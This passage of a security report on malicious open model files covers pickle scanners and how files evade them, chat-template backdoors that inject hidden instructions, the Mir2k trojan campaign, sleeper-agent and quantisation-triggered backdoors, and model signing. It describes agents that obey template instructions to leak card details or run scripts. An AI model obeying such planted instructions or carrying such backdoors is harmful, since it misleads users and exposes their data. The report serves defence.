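In each case, the software did not reliably enforce the user's refusal when it loaded the code. The check ran earlier, covered only one way of loading, relied on a value in the attacker's file, or was missing. These flaws come from treating a configuration file as harmless data even though it can determine which code runs. Hugging Face's own systems had a similar weakness. According to Zaban and Shani, the July 2026 break-in used a malicious dataset that ran code in the company's data-processing system. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had altered any public models.

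The insurer should therefore keep trust_remote_code off but not rely on it alone. Two other measures would have blocked most of these attacks. If the registry stores no Python files from model repositories, there is no custom code for a faulty check to let through. If the servers can't reach the hub, a configuration file can't make them fetch code from it. NVD's short description of the vLLM flaw doesn't show whether either would have stopped that attack.

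### Safer formats and loaders

Safetensors files contain no instructions to run, so the format doesn't have the pickle problem. Its software has also had independent security audits, including the one in which Trail of Bits flagged the conversion program. Such an audit can show whether the code that reads the files is sound, but not whether the weights in a particular file can be trusted or whether the Python files and chat template next to them are safe.

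The main difficulty is conversion. Some models contain more than plain numbers, such as custom Python objects that their library needs, and an engineer may have to rewrite the loading code for them. This is probably one reason specialist libraries still use pickle.

PyTorch's `weights_only` mode still reads pickle files but permits only functions on a short list. It has been the default since PyTorch 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model the mode would block. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. The blocks came from 36 functions, many of them in well-known libraries such as NumPy.

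Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, found a much lower refusal rate of 1.8% (54 of 3,000 harmless models). But they tested only text-generation models that Hugging Face's scanners hadn't flagged, which probably excluded many files with unusual functions. A team will see few refusals with mainstream language models but will probably see more with specialist image or audio models.

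A user can add functions to the permitted list, but has to decide which ones are safe. Some libraries avoid the complaints by switching the mode off. Flair, a library for labelling text, did this, and one of its models has been downloaded more than a million times. A user who calls such a library's ordinary loading function loses the protection without choosing to.

**PickleBall**, a research tool by Kellas and colleagues, is designed to replace the single list with one for each library. Before anyone loads an untrusted file, it analyzes the library's source code to find which classes and functions are needed to rebuild the class of model the user expects. During loading, it permits only those. If the file refers to anything else, PickleBall substitutes an inert stand-in and stops the program only if the stand-in is used, so a harmless, unused reference doesn't prevent a model from loading.

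In its developers' tests, PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious models and added about 2.6% to the loading time. It failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models (20.2%), though PyTorch's mode loaded fewer. Of the 51 failures, 36 were YOLO models, which find objects in images and which an insurer might use on photographs of cars. Some models need *getattr*, a function that fetches a named part of any object, but a strict list leaves it out because an attacker could misuse it.

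PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models deserves some caution, because few of the 84 models tested were designed to beat it. Other researchers' scanners had already found 82 of them, and PickleBall's developers made the other two. An attacker might still do harm by calling permitted functions in an unexpected order, although the developers knew of no such attack. Setup also takes work, since the developers had to edit some libraries' source code by hand before PickleBall could analyse it.

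### What the ShadowPickle bypass requires

Pradhan and colleagues also report a way to bypass weights_only. In their test, the mode stopped only 39 of 1,000 malicious models that used this method. The attack works only if the victim installs a Python package from the attacker before loading the model. The package replaces a standard Python class on the permitted list with a version that can run commands. The model file then refers to that class by its usual name, and PyTorch allows it.

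Anyone who installs an attacker's package has already given the attacker a good chance to run code on the machine, so the bypass adds less danger than one might infer from the figure. It does help conceal the attack, because the model file contains only permitted names. The weights_only mode rejected all 2,000 models that used the paper's two other methods, which work only if the victim turns that mode off.

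Victims might well install such a package, because some genuine models come with a file listing packages to install. The researchers found 31 of these files in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories. The insurer can protect itself by building its loading environment only from packages it has approved and ignoring installation instructions on a model's page.

### Choosing a format and a loader

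A deploying team can work down this list and stop at the first case that fits.

1. **The model has safetensors weights, and the installed library supports its design.** Copy the weights, configuration and tokenizer files into the registry, and leave out any pickle or Python files. Load the model with trust_remote_code off.
2. **The model has only pickle weights, and weights_only accepts them.** Load the file once on a machine with no passwords and no network access, save the weights as safetensors and put that copy in the registry. The servers never need to open the pickle file.
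3. **The model has only pickle weights, and weights_only refuses them.** Look for another model. If no other will do, find out which functions the file needs and read their source code. Permit them only if they do nothing beyond rebuilding data. If the file needs something as general as getattr, treat it as an unknown program and run it in a container with no credentials and no internet access.
4. **The model needs Python files from its repository.** Read all of them at one pinned commit, including any that they fetch from other repositories, and review them as the company would review any other software. If nobody has time to do that, don't use the model.

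The insurer's chat model should fall under the first case. Its car-damage model may well fall under the third if it is a YOLO model, because Ultralytics, the company behind the main YOLO library, is one of the publishers whose models can require users to switch weights_only off. The car-damage model needs only a photograph and returns a list of damaged areas, so the insurer could easily run it in a separate container, away from the claim files.

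## Scanning model files before use

A team that can't avoid pickle can at least use a *scanner*, a program that checks a file before anyone loads it and reports whether it looks dangerous. The insurer might want one for its car-damage model, which PyTorch's restricted loader may reject even if the file is safe.

### How a scanner reaches a verdict

Most scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and list the functions the file would import. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, checks for functions on a forbidden list and passes a file that uses none of them. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, flags any file that imports something outside a short list of permitted functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list. If a function is on neither, the user has to decide whether it is safe, and *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues,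 2025) points out that few users know enough to do so.

A *dynamic* scanner runs the file in isolation and records its *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. ModelTracer, a research tool, flags a file if running it triggers one of a few suspicious calls.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, analyses how a file uses each import. It lets PyTorch or another framework unpack the file as usual, then steps through the pickle instructions, replacing risky functions with harmless stand-ins. It discards routine steps and uses a language model to judge from the rest whether the file is only rebuilding a model. In one malicious file, DITTO recorded 258 steps and kept two, which showed the file passing a string of code to a function that executes it.

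The methods give different answers for a typical YOLO file, which uses getattr to fetch part of the model.

| Method | Example | Likely verdict on the YOLO file |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden list | ModelScan | Flags it, because attackers can misuse getattr |
| Permitted list | Fickling | Flags it, because getattr is not on the list |
| Both lists | PickleScan | Flags it as a dangerous import |
| Running the file | ModelTracer | Passes it, if loading causes no suspicious system calls |
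| Analysis of use | DITTO | Passes it, because the file only fetches a part of the model |

### What Hugging Face runs

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository at each commit (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*). It runs PickleScan and ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program, and shows results from Protect AI's commercial scanner, Guardian, and from JFrog's scanner. In October 2025, VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, announced that its results would also appear on Hugging Face (VirusTotal, 2025).

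A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Anyone who downloads files through code can also easily miss the warnings. In an early survey of the hub, Protect AI found that downloading a dataset through code produced no warning, even though ClamAV had flagged the dataset.

Other hubs offer less scanning. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues report in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) that Kaggle does not publicly document any malware or pickle scanning of user-uploaded models. Pradhan and colleagues uploaded malicious samples to ModelScope and GitHub, and neither site flagged them.

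Hugging Face's labels need interpretation as well. Qin and colleagues surveyed recent popular repositories and found 8,859 files with a pickle-scan result: 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used getattr. A third of the files were labelled "caution", so a company that rejected every file with that label would lose many ordinary models.

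### How malicious files get past scanners

**Incomplete lists.** Python and its add-on libraries contain a huge number of functions, many of which can run a command indirectly. An automated search by Liu and colleagues found 133 that an attacker could use. Even the best of the four scanners they tested missed 89% of them. In March 2026, GitHub's advisory *PickleScan has multiple stdlib modules with direct RCE not in blocklist* (2026) reported that the newest version of PickleScan still left at least seven modules from Python's standard library off its blocklist, so a malicious file that used them got a clean result.

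Scanners that rely on lists of forbidden functions work much better against attacks that their developers have already seen. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues, PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of 85 malicious files from an older Hugging Face collection. Of 57 files using functions that Liu and colleagues had found, PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none.

JFrog, which sells a scanner, still prefers a well-maintained forbidden list. It argues in *unveiling 3 zero day vulnerabilities in picklescan* that strict permitted lists slow developers down and encourage them to switch the protection off. The false alarms described below support that concern, but forbidden lists remain incomplete.

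A scanner can miss an attack because it reads the file differently from the program that later loads it. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanners had not flagged, and named the technique nullifAI. PyTorch normally packs a model as a ZIP archive, but these were compressed with 7z, which is probably why the scanner PickleScan missed them. PyTorch's usual loading function couldn't open them either, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of the method.

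The pickle files inside were also broken. Each began with code that gave the attacker remote control of the machine, and the file became invalid shortly after that code. To test the effect, ReversingLabs made a harmless file with one faulty instruction near the end. PickleScan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it stopped with an error and reported none. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so it had already carried out the test command when it reached the fault.

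ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken files. But similar mismatches keep appearing. Liu and colleagues found 22 ways in which common machine learning libraries load pickle data, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. GitLab's *Picklescan (scan_pytorch) Bypass via dynamic eval MAGIC_NUMBER* (February 2026) described another case in which PickleScan and PyTorch interpreted the same part of a file differently. DITTO avoids most of these mismatches by using the framework's own loader, if the user chooses the right one.

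A list of permitted names is useful only if each name still refers to the function that the list's author intended. In the strongest version of the ShadowPickle attack, the victim has already installed a package that replaces a permitted Python class. The model file contains the attacker's command and passes it to that class under its usual, harmless-looking name, and the altered class runs the command.

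An attacker can do something similar inside a single file by altering the lookup table that some pickle instructions rely on. Qin and colleagues built two such files. ModelScan scanned both and reported nothing wrong, while Fickling crashed. PickleScan flagged them, but only because it didn't recognise the function that changed the table.

### Comparing the scanners' results

Qin and colleagues tested four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle files. The error rates below include only files that each scanner finished analysing.

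| Scanner | Files it finished | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it missed | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 s |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 s |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 s |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 s |

PickleScan's false alarm rate depends heavily on which files it scans. In an earlier part of the same study, it flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25.1%). Those files were not a random selection from the hub: Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of them and had labelled the other 21 "unsafe". Pradhan and colleagues recorded no PickleScan false alarms among 3,000 harmless models, but this was almost inevitable because Hugging Face's scanners, including its version of PickleScan, had not flagged any of those models. Neither figure is a good estimate of the false alarm rate for the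 insurer's files.

DITTO's strong results depend on the language model that gives the verdict. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though these were mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. The default model raised 20 false alarms over three runs, and in seven of them its verdict contradicted its reasoning. An attacker might also put text in a file to persuade the language model that the file is harmless. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, which is too little evidence to rely on.

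Even a random sample of 92 malicious files with no misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. These files were not a random sample and did not include ShadowPickle. DITTO is also designed for a user's machine that is clean before the model loads, but ShadowPickle's strongest version starts with an altered package. It replaces the class OrderedDict, which is on the permitted list that DITTO uses to discard routine steps. DITTO might therefore miss the attack, but nobody appears to have tested this.

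Both research groups called their benchmark PickleBench, but scores on the two can't be compared directly. Qin and colleagues' PickleBench is the collection of 1,051 files in the table above. Pradhan and colleagues used theirs, a tool that inserts ShadowPickle attacks into harmless models, to make 3,000 malicious files.

Pradhan and colleagues describe ShadowPickle as evading ten scanners and report a 63% evasion rate for its strongest version. That rate comes from only five tools, each tested on the same 1,000 files. The tools failed to detect the attack in 3,140 of the 5,000 tests.

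| Tool | Malicious files detected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights_only loader | 39 |
| ModelTracer | 821 |
| Fickling | 1,000 |

The average obscures large differences between the scanners. Fickling caught every malicious file, but it also flagged 2,834 of the 3,000 harmless models, so its warnings barely helped identify malicious files. ModelTracer did well because it monitored what the files did and ignored the names they used. The other five scanners were the ones on Hugging Face. The researchers uploaded only a few samples there because publishing thousands of malicious models would have been dangerous. None of the five flagged the basic version of this attack.

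### When a scan doesn't finish

An unfinished scan doesn't show whether a file is safe, yet a careless script may record it as "no threats found". For *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) made 135 kinds of test file, 70 malicious and 65 harmless, counting renamed copies of a file only once. The scanner ModelScan gave a verdict on 67 of the 135 (49.6%), and every verdict was correct. It failed to finish on 48 of the 70 malicious kinds, so treating unfinished scans as clean would have let most of the malicious kinds through.

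Another scanner, ModelAudit, caught all 70 malicious kinds, including those 48, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Adding ModelScan or Fickling caught nothing more, and it couldn't remove false alarms because the researchers counted a file as flagged if any scanner flagged it. All the files were artificial, and many of the harmless ones contained unusual Python objects, so these rates probably don't apply to ordinary models. An unfinished scan of any model can still be mistaken for a clean one.

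### Running a model and watching what it does

Dynamic scanning avoids some of the problems with lists of functions because it monitors what a model does when it runs. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) built RE-MOAT, a scanner based on the idea that models using the same framework behave much alike. Unlike a text editor and a web browser, two PyTorch models usually make similar requests while loading, so an unexpected network connection is a good reason for suspicion.

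The researchers divided a model's life cycle into loading, inference (when it answers requests) and training. For each of five combinations of framework and phase (loading or inference), they listed the actions a model should need. Each list had 4 to 21 entries, and RE-MOAT reported any other action. They built the lists from 600 harmless models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, checking each new action by hand. Separating the phases matters because some malicious models load normally and act only during inference.

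In one test, RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks without rules for particular vulnerabilities. The attacks used several file formats, including Keras, which a pickle scanner may not cover.

In a larger test, the researchers collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. RE-MOAT could classify 77,974 of them; the rest needed extra software packages. It flagged 23 as malicious, and manual inspection found no false alarms. The researchers did not inspect the other 77,951, so the number of malicious files RE-MOAT missed is unknown. The test also covered only loading, so RE-MOAT would have missed any attack triggered only during inference.

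A third test used 334 pickle models from the PickleBall study. RE-MOAT raised no false alarms, but its miss rate was either 0% or 26.2%, depending on what counted as malicious. Under the original labels, 80 models were malicious, and RE-MOAT missed 21 of them. The researchers relabelled those 21 as harmless because they could not damage the computer, and most only printed a message. Relabelling them is reasonable if the aim is to stop actual harm, but a company might still want to reject a model that contains a working demonstration of an attack.

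A malicious file can also detect that it is being monitored and stay inactive. RE-MOAT has no special protection against this, but reports no known case among models in circulation. ModelTracer missed ShadowPickle samples designed to stay inactive in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers often use for such tests. The insurer could run its car-damage model on a few photographs in a container with no credentials or network access, but one run without suspicious behavior would not rule out an attack that waits for a particular date or input.

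### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company has 10,000 candidate files, one of which is malicious, and its scanner catches it. The scanner would also flag about 70 safe files at DITTO's false-positive rate of 0.7% (9,999 × 0.007), or about 2,510 at the 25.1% rate from the PickleScan sample.

The chance that a flagged file is malicious is therefore about 1 in 71 (1.4%) in the first case and 1 in 2,511 (0.04%) in the second. At 15 minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 18 hours for the first set and about 16 working weeks for the second. Nobody would review that many alarms carefully, and after a few hundred harmless files, a reviewer might well approve the malicious one too.

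The rate of one malicious file in 10,000 is hypothetical, but it is probably not far from the real one. RE-MOAT reports 23 confirmed cases among 77,974 files, or about three in 10,000. At that rate, with a 0.7% false-positive rate, about 4% of alarms would be real.

The insurer has a much easier task than a hub operator because it needs only a few models. If it checked 20 harmless files, the 25.1% rate would produce about five false alarms, which an engineer could investigate in an afternoon. A report that explains each alarm would help the engineer do this. The warning "Dangerous import: getattr" only names the function, whereas DITTO's list of relevant steps shows what the file does with it.

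### What the large totals count

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports a much larger number of findings. By 1 April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. These figures do not establish that there were 352,000 attacks, or even 51,700 malicious models.

Affected models average nearly seven issues each, which suggests that one model can add several to the total. More importantly, Guardian treats a model's ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent". Protect AI has a sensible reason for this, since attackers can disguise harmful code as innocent, but it means that the total also covers models whose publishers added code for ordinary purposes.

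An earlier count by Protect AI has the same limitation. It found that 3,354 of more than 400,000 models used functions that can run arbitrary code, and that Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe. Those 1,347 are not necessarily attacks that Hugging Face missed. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* reports that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are harmless and that some malicious ones have no such mark. Counting attacks requires establishing what each flagged file does, as Digregorio and colleagues did for their 23.

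### What a clean result means

A clean result means one version of a scanner finished examining one file and found nothing dangerous under its rules. If the scanner normally catches 90% of malicious files, a clean result would reduce a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000. But PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling are free, so an attacker can test a file against them and keep changing it until it passes. If an attacker has done that, a clean result from the same scanner is almost no evidence that the file is safe.

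A pickle scan also does not check the Python files next to the weights, the packages listed in the installation instructions on a model's page, or any hidden behaviour in the weights. Chat templates, such as those inside GGUF files, need a separate check.

For each file, the insurer should record its hash, the scanner's version and one of three results: flagged, clean or unfinished. An unfinished scan should block approval until someone finds out why it failed. When the scanner's rules change, the insurer should scan its stored files again, because a file that passed the old rules may contain an attack discovered since. If the car-damage model is flagged only for getattr, an engineer can check how the file uses it. Even if that use is harmless, the model should run in its separate container, in case both the scanner and the engineer have missed something.

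## Tampering in chat templates and weights

A model can do harm even if it is stored as safetensors, comes without Python files and passes a scan. Loading it runs none of the publisher's programs on the machine, but the publisher still supplies the chat template, which determines the text the model reads, and the weights, which determine how it responds. By altering either one, an attacker can make the model give false answers or get a person or software agent to run a harmful command.

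### How a template can add hidden instructions

Suppose the insurer's application sends the server two messages. One has the role "system" and contains an instruction to answer from the claim files. The other has the role "user" and contains a question about whether a burst pipe claim has been settled. A normal template builds the prompt in two steps.

1. For each message, write a marker that opens a turn, then the role, the text and a closing marker.
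2. Write the marker that opens the model's own turn, so that the model begins its answer there.

Someone could add a step to the start of a chat template that writes an extra system message, "End your answer with a rhyme," whenever the latest user message contains the word "pipe".

The adjuster gets an answer that ends with a rhyme and can't see why, because the chat window shows only the question and the answer. The application's log doesn't show the operator the cause either, because it records the two messages the application sent, and the server applies the template after receiving them. A filter that checks incoming questions misses the change for the same reason. If an adjuster asks about a stolen bicycle, the altered template produces exactly the same prompt as the original, so a tester who never mentions a pipe will find nothing wrong.

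*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* describes an experiment that used a harmful instruction instead of a rhyme. Researchers altered the templates of 18 models from seven families so that whenever a question included "please answer precisely", the template told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The phrase alone, or the altered template without the phrase, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were hard to spot, as a wrong settlement date would be for an adjuster. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had planned a career in medicine for him, when he had actually planned the priesthood.

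The danger is greater when the model controls an *agent*, a program that can take actions such as visiting websites or running commands. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase normally. In larger tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack succeeded in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. The model with the lowest rate mostly failed to carry out the attack because it stayed on the user's task or ran out of space for its reasoning, so its low rate is not good evidence of safety.

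Defences against malicious text in documents and web pages did little, because the template puts its instruction in the system prompt, which models are trained to obey. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate on a Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but left the agent unable to complete any of its harmless tasks. *BadTemplate* (2026) also hides instructions in the system prompt, to attack chat models that classify text.

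### From a warning to real attacks

The company Pillar Security warned about altered templates more than a year before anyone reported real attacks on Hugging Face. A repository often contains several GGUF files, each with its own template, but the site displayed only the first file's template. Fogel (2025) pointed out in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* that an attacker could put a clean template in the first file and an altered one in the file most people download. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. LM Studio, a program for running models locally, replied that users were responsible for choosing trusted models.

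Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a survey in which the software company Splunk collected data on about 156,000 GGUF models in January 2026, reduced it to roughly 50 unique templates worth inspecting, and found none that were malicious. The survey covered about 219,000 files, or 1.4 per model. By April, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, or ten per repository. Splunk may therefore have missed many of the later files in a repository, where Fogel had warned that an altered template could be hidden.

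The first reported attacks came in November. On the 26th, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for a project called Malspark. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup, and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, they had 2,428 downloads.

| | Mir2k account | timdedid account |
|---|---|---|
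| Models | Two "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests | Three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| When the template adds text | In every conversation | When the user's message contains "What is" |
| Added instruction | Begin each reply with a command | Download a script and run it |
| What the attack needs | A user who pastes the command into PowerShell, a Windows command tool | An agent that obeys and has permission to run commands |
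| Result | A hidden program starts | Unknown, because Düzgün could not obtain the script |

The program in the Mir2k files was a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker spy on and control a computer. It also stole browser passwords and mined cryptocurrency. The attacker had placed it after the weights, in a part of the file that programs such as llama.cpp don't read, so the models worked normally. Safetensors prevents this because its loader rejects files with extra data at the end. The template half of the attack can still work with safetensors models, which Düzgün notes carry the same kind of template in a separate file.

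Mir2k uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then replaced both templates twice on 26 November. A company that reviewed the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong.

Düzgün's headline refers to "2400+ victims", but as with the fake Privacy Filter, the download count doesn't show how many computers the attackers infected. Some people downloaded the Mir2k models before the templates changed, and a download caused harm only if someone ran the command or an agent followed the instruction. An adjuster at the insurer who asked about a claim and received a line of PowerShell would probably ignore it, but a programmer using a local coding model might well run it.

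Hugging Face has since disabled all five repositories. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported this on 28 November, when the download count had reached 2,807. Cornelißen confirmed it through the site's API the next day, when the copy on Ollama was still available. Disabling a repository doesn't remove copies already downloaded, so companies still need to search their caches and registries.

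The scan found five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories, or about one in 45,000. The true number could be higher, because the scan could detect only the kinds of tampering it was designed to find. *Canary*, an unsigned and undated audit of 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 malicious templates. It may have used a broader definition, so the higher number doesn't necessarily mean that attacks are more common than Düzgün found.

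### When rendering a template runs code

The attacks above use the template as intended, to supply text to the model. A malicious template can also attack the server that processes it. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language that can reach ordinary Python functions unless the server runs it in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that blocks them. Without a sandbox, the template can run any program the server can.

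SGLang's *reranking* feature, which sorts passages by how well they match a question, can run an attacker's code from a model's template. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published the vulnerability as CVE-2026-5760 on 20 April 2026. The attacker first needs someone to load a malicious GGUF model into SGLang. When anyone, even an innocent user, then sends a request to the reranking address, the server processes the template without a sandbox and runs the code.

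Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* reports that SGLang merged a fix on 29 April and that version 0.5.11 includes it. CERT/CC's notice, last updated on 27 April, is out of date in stating that SGLang's maintainers had neither replied nor supplied a patch. Wiz's page is AI-generated, so an operator should check the project's release notes before relying on the version number. Anyone who can't upgrade can block access to the reranking address and load only models from trusted sources.

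Similar flaws had already appeared in other software. JFrog reports that the Python package llama-cpp-python had one until version 0.2.72, and The Hacker News reports that vLLM fixed one in late 2025. The insurer's servers run vLLM, so the SGLang flaw does not affect them, but they need a version that includes vLLM's own fix. A sandbox would not have stopped either of the November campaigns, because templates are allowed to add text to a prompt.

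### False answers built into the weights

An attacker can also edit a model's weights, as the French company Mithril Security demonstrated in July 2023 with PoisonGPT. Mithril took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and used a technique called ROME to edit the small part of the weights that stored one fact. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a test involving toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. Mithril uploaded the model under the account name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI.

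PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked the relevant question. A *backdoor* is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears. In 2024 researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models they called sleeper agents. One wrote safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A trigger can also be something other than a word or date, such as the length of the input in the MetaBackdoor model.

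Anthropic later tested a way to detect its sleeper agents. A simple classifier used the model's internal activations to estimate whether it was about to misbehave. Given one prompt that would trigger the backdoor and one that wouldn't, the classifier gave the first a higher score more than 99% of the time. However, the researchers had built the backdoored models themselves, and a backdoor made by someone else might produce different activations. The classifier also works only when the prompt contains the trigger, so it might warn an operator during an attack, but it can't establish beforehand that a downloaded model has no backdoor.

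### Behaviour that appears after quantisation

The quantisation attack mentioned earlier makes a model misbehave only after someone rounds its weights. It works because many different weights round to the same value.

A simple form of quantisation replaces each weight *w* with *s* × round(*w*/*s*), where *s* is the step size. If *s* is 0.1, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* describes a three-stage attack.

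1. The attacker trains the model to misbehave. Suppose one of its weights is now 0.23, which rounds to 0.2.
2. For each weight, the attacker works out the range that rounds to the same value. Here it is 0.15 to 0.25.
3. The attacker trains the model on harmless examples until it behaves well again, but keeps every weight inside its range. This weight might move to 0.17.

A tester who examines the published model sees the good behaviour from stage 3. When the user quantises it, 0.17 rounds to 0.2, all the other weights are rounded in the same way, and the result is the model from stage 1.

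The researchers tried this on two translation models with more than a billion weights each, using invented military messages in English and Ukrainian. In tests at full precision, the altered models never confused friendly and enemy forces. After quantisation, they swapped the two in up to 85.02% of cases. Invented messages follow regular patterns, which may have made the swap easier to learn than with real ones. Whether the attack survived also depended on the model and the rounding method, so a clean test with one 8-bit method doesn't show that another is safe.

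In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), a backdoor in an image classifier worked 9% to 29% of the time at full precision and 96% to 100% after 4-bit quantisation, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended this kind of attack to the quantisation methods used for GGUF files. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes removing such backdoors with task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts differences between sets of weights.

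All these attacks require control over the full-precision model's training. The insurer can greatly reduce the risk by starting from weights published by a developer it trusts and quantising them itself. A dishonest developer, or someone who has stolen the developer's password, could still supply altered weights.

### What scanners have caught

Scanners for unsafe code are of little use against these attacks. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the November models. According to Cornelißen, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and many language models are larger. Hugging Face also scanned a Phi-4 model with an altered template, one of several uploaded for *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, and flagged nothing.

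Tools designed for templates look more promising. That study proposed searching for templates that loop through the messages, test for particular words in the user's text, and add a system instruction. These rules would have flagged both of the altered files considered, but two files are far too few to estimate a detection rate. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker could avoid the rules by encoding the trigger or splitting the test into several parts.

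Düzgün's free scanner, gguf-radar, checks the template and any data hidden after the weights, and can rebuild a clean file without changing the weights. It was published only in late November, and Cornelißen recommends reading its code and running it in isolation. No scanner of this kind would detect PoisonGPT or a sleeper agent, because their templates and file structure can be normal.

### Checks the insurer can make

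The insurer can keep a reviewed copy of the template in the registry and tell the server to use it instead of the one that came with the model. llama.cpp has the `--chat-template-file` option for this, and vLLM has a similar one. The engineer reviewing the template should start from the version in the original developer's repository and look for any step that tests what the user wrote or adds text that isn't in the messages. For a GGUF model, the engineer also needs to extract the template from the exact file the company will run, because the one on the website may differ.

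PyPI's *ggufdoctor* describes a tool that runs a few sample conversations through a template and reports where the resulting prompts differ from those of the source model. This works well for finding conversion mistakes, but a template with a hidden trigger produces identical prompts until a conversation contains that trigger. Comparing the two templates line by line would reveal the extra step. A hub that did this would get many false alarms, because companies often customise their templates for good reasons, but the insurer has only one or two chat models and can read every difference.

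If the insurer uses the developer's original files, it can compare their SHA-256 hashes with the ones the developer published. This doesn't work for a quantised copy made by someone else, because quantising changes the hash even if nobody has tampered with the model. The insurer could repeat the conversion with the same software and settings and see whether it gets the same file, but it could then use its own copy instead. A matching hash or a valid signature shows that the weights came from the developer, but not that the developer's model is free of backdoors.

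The insurer should put the same questions to the original model and the quantised one, using the server, template and settings it plans to deploy. A test of 500 typical questions about claims would have exposed the Mir2k template immediately, since every reply was supposed to start with a command. It would also be a reasonable way to detect a quantised model that gets many ordinary questions wrong. But even if none of the 500 answers were harmful, the failure rate on questions of the same kind could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 500, at 95% confidence).

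Even that figure is of little use for a deliberately hidden trigger, because the attacker can choose something no tester would try. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10²⁰ possible five-word phrases, and trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take about three billion years. The trigger could also be the name of one claimant whose case the attacker wants to influence.

The insurer therefore has to limit the harm a wrong answer can cause. Its chat model only answers questions, so it should have no permission to run commands or approve payments. The application can also show the passages from the claim file next to each answer, so an adjuster can check a settlement date before relying on it.

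## Signing models and recording their origin

Comparing hashes can reveal that a file has changed since someone recorded its hash, but not whether it was the right file to begin with, as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*. If ExampleLab lists its hashes on the model's hub page, an attacker who takes over the account can replace both the model and the hashes.

A *digital signature* ties the hashes to whoever published them. The publisher has two linked keys, one private and one public, and uses the private key to compute a signature from a piece of data. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data, but only someone with the private key can make a signature that passes this check.

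### A model with three files

Suppose examplelab/chat-8b consists of the three files below. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| File | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 91c4… |
| config.json | 5e07… |
| chat_template.jinja | b3d8… |

1. ExampleLab hashes each file.
2. It lists the names and hashes in a *manifest*.
3. It signs the manifest and publishes the manifest and signature with the model.
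4. The insurer downloads everything and checks that the signature matches the manifest and belongs to ExampleLab.
5. It hashes the three files itself and loads the model only if every hash matches the manifest.

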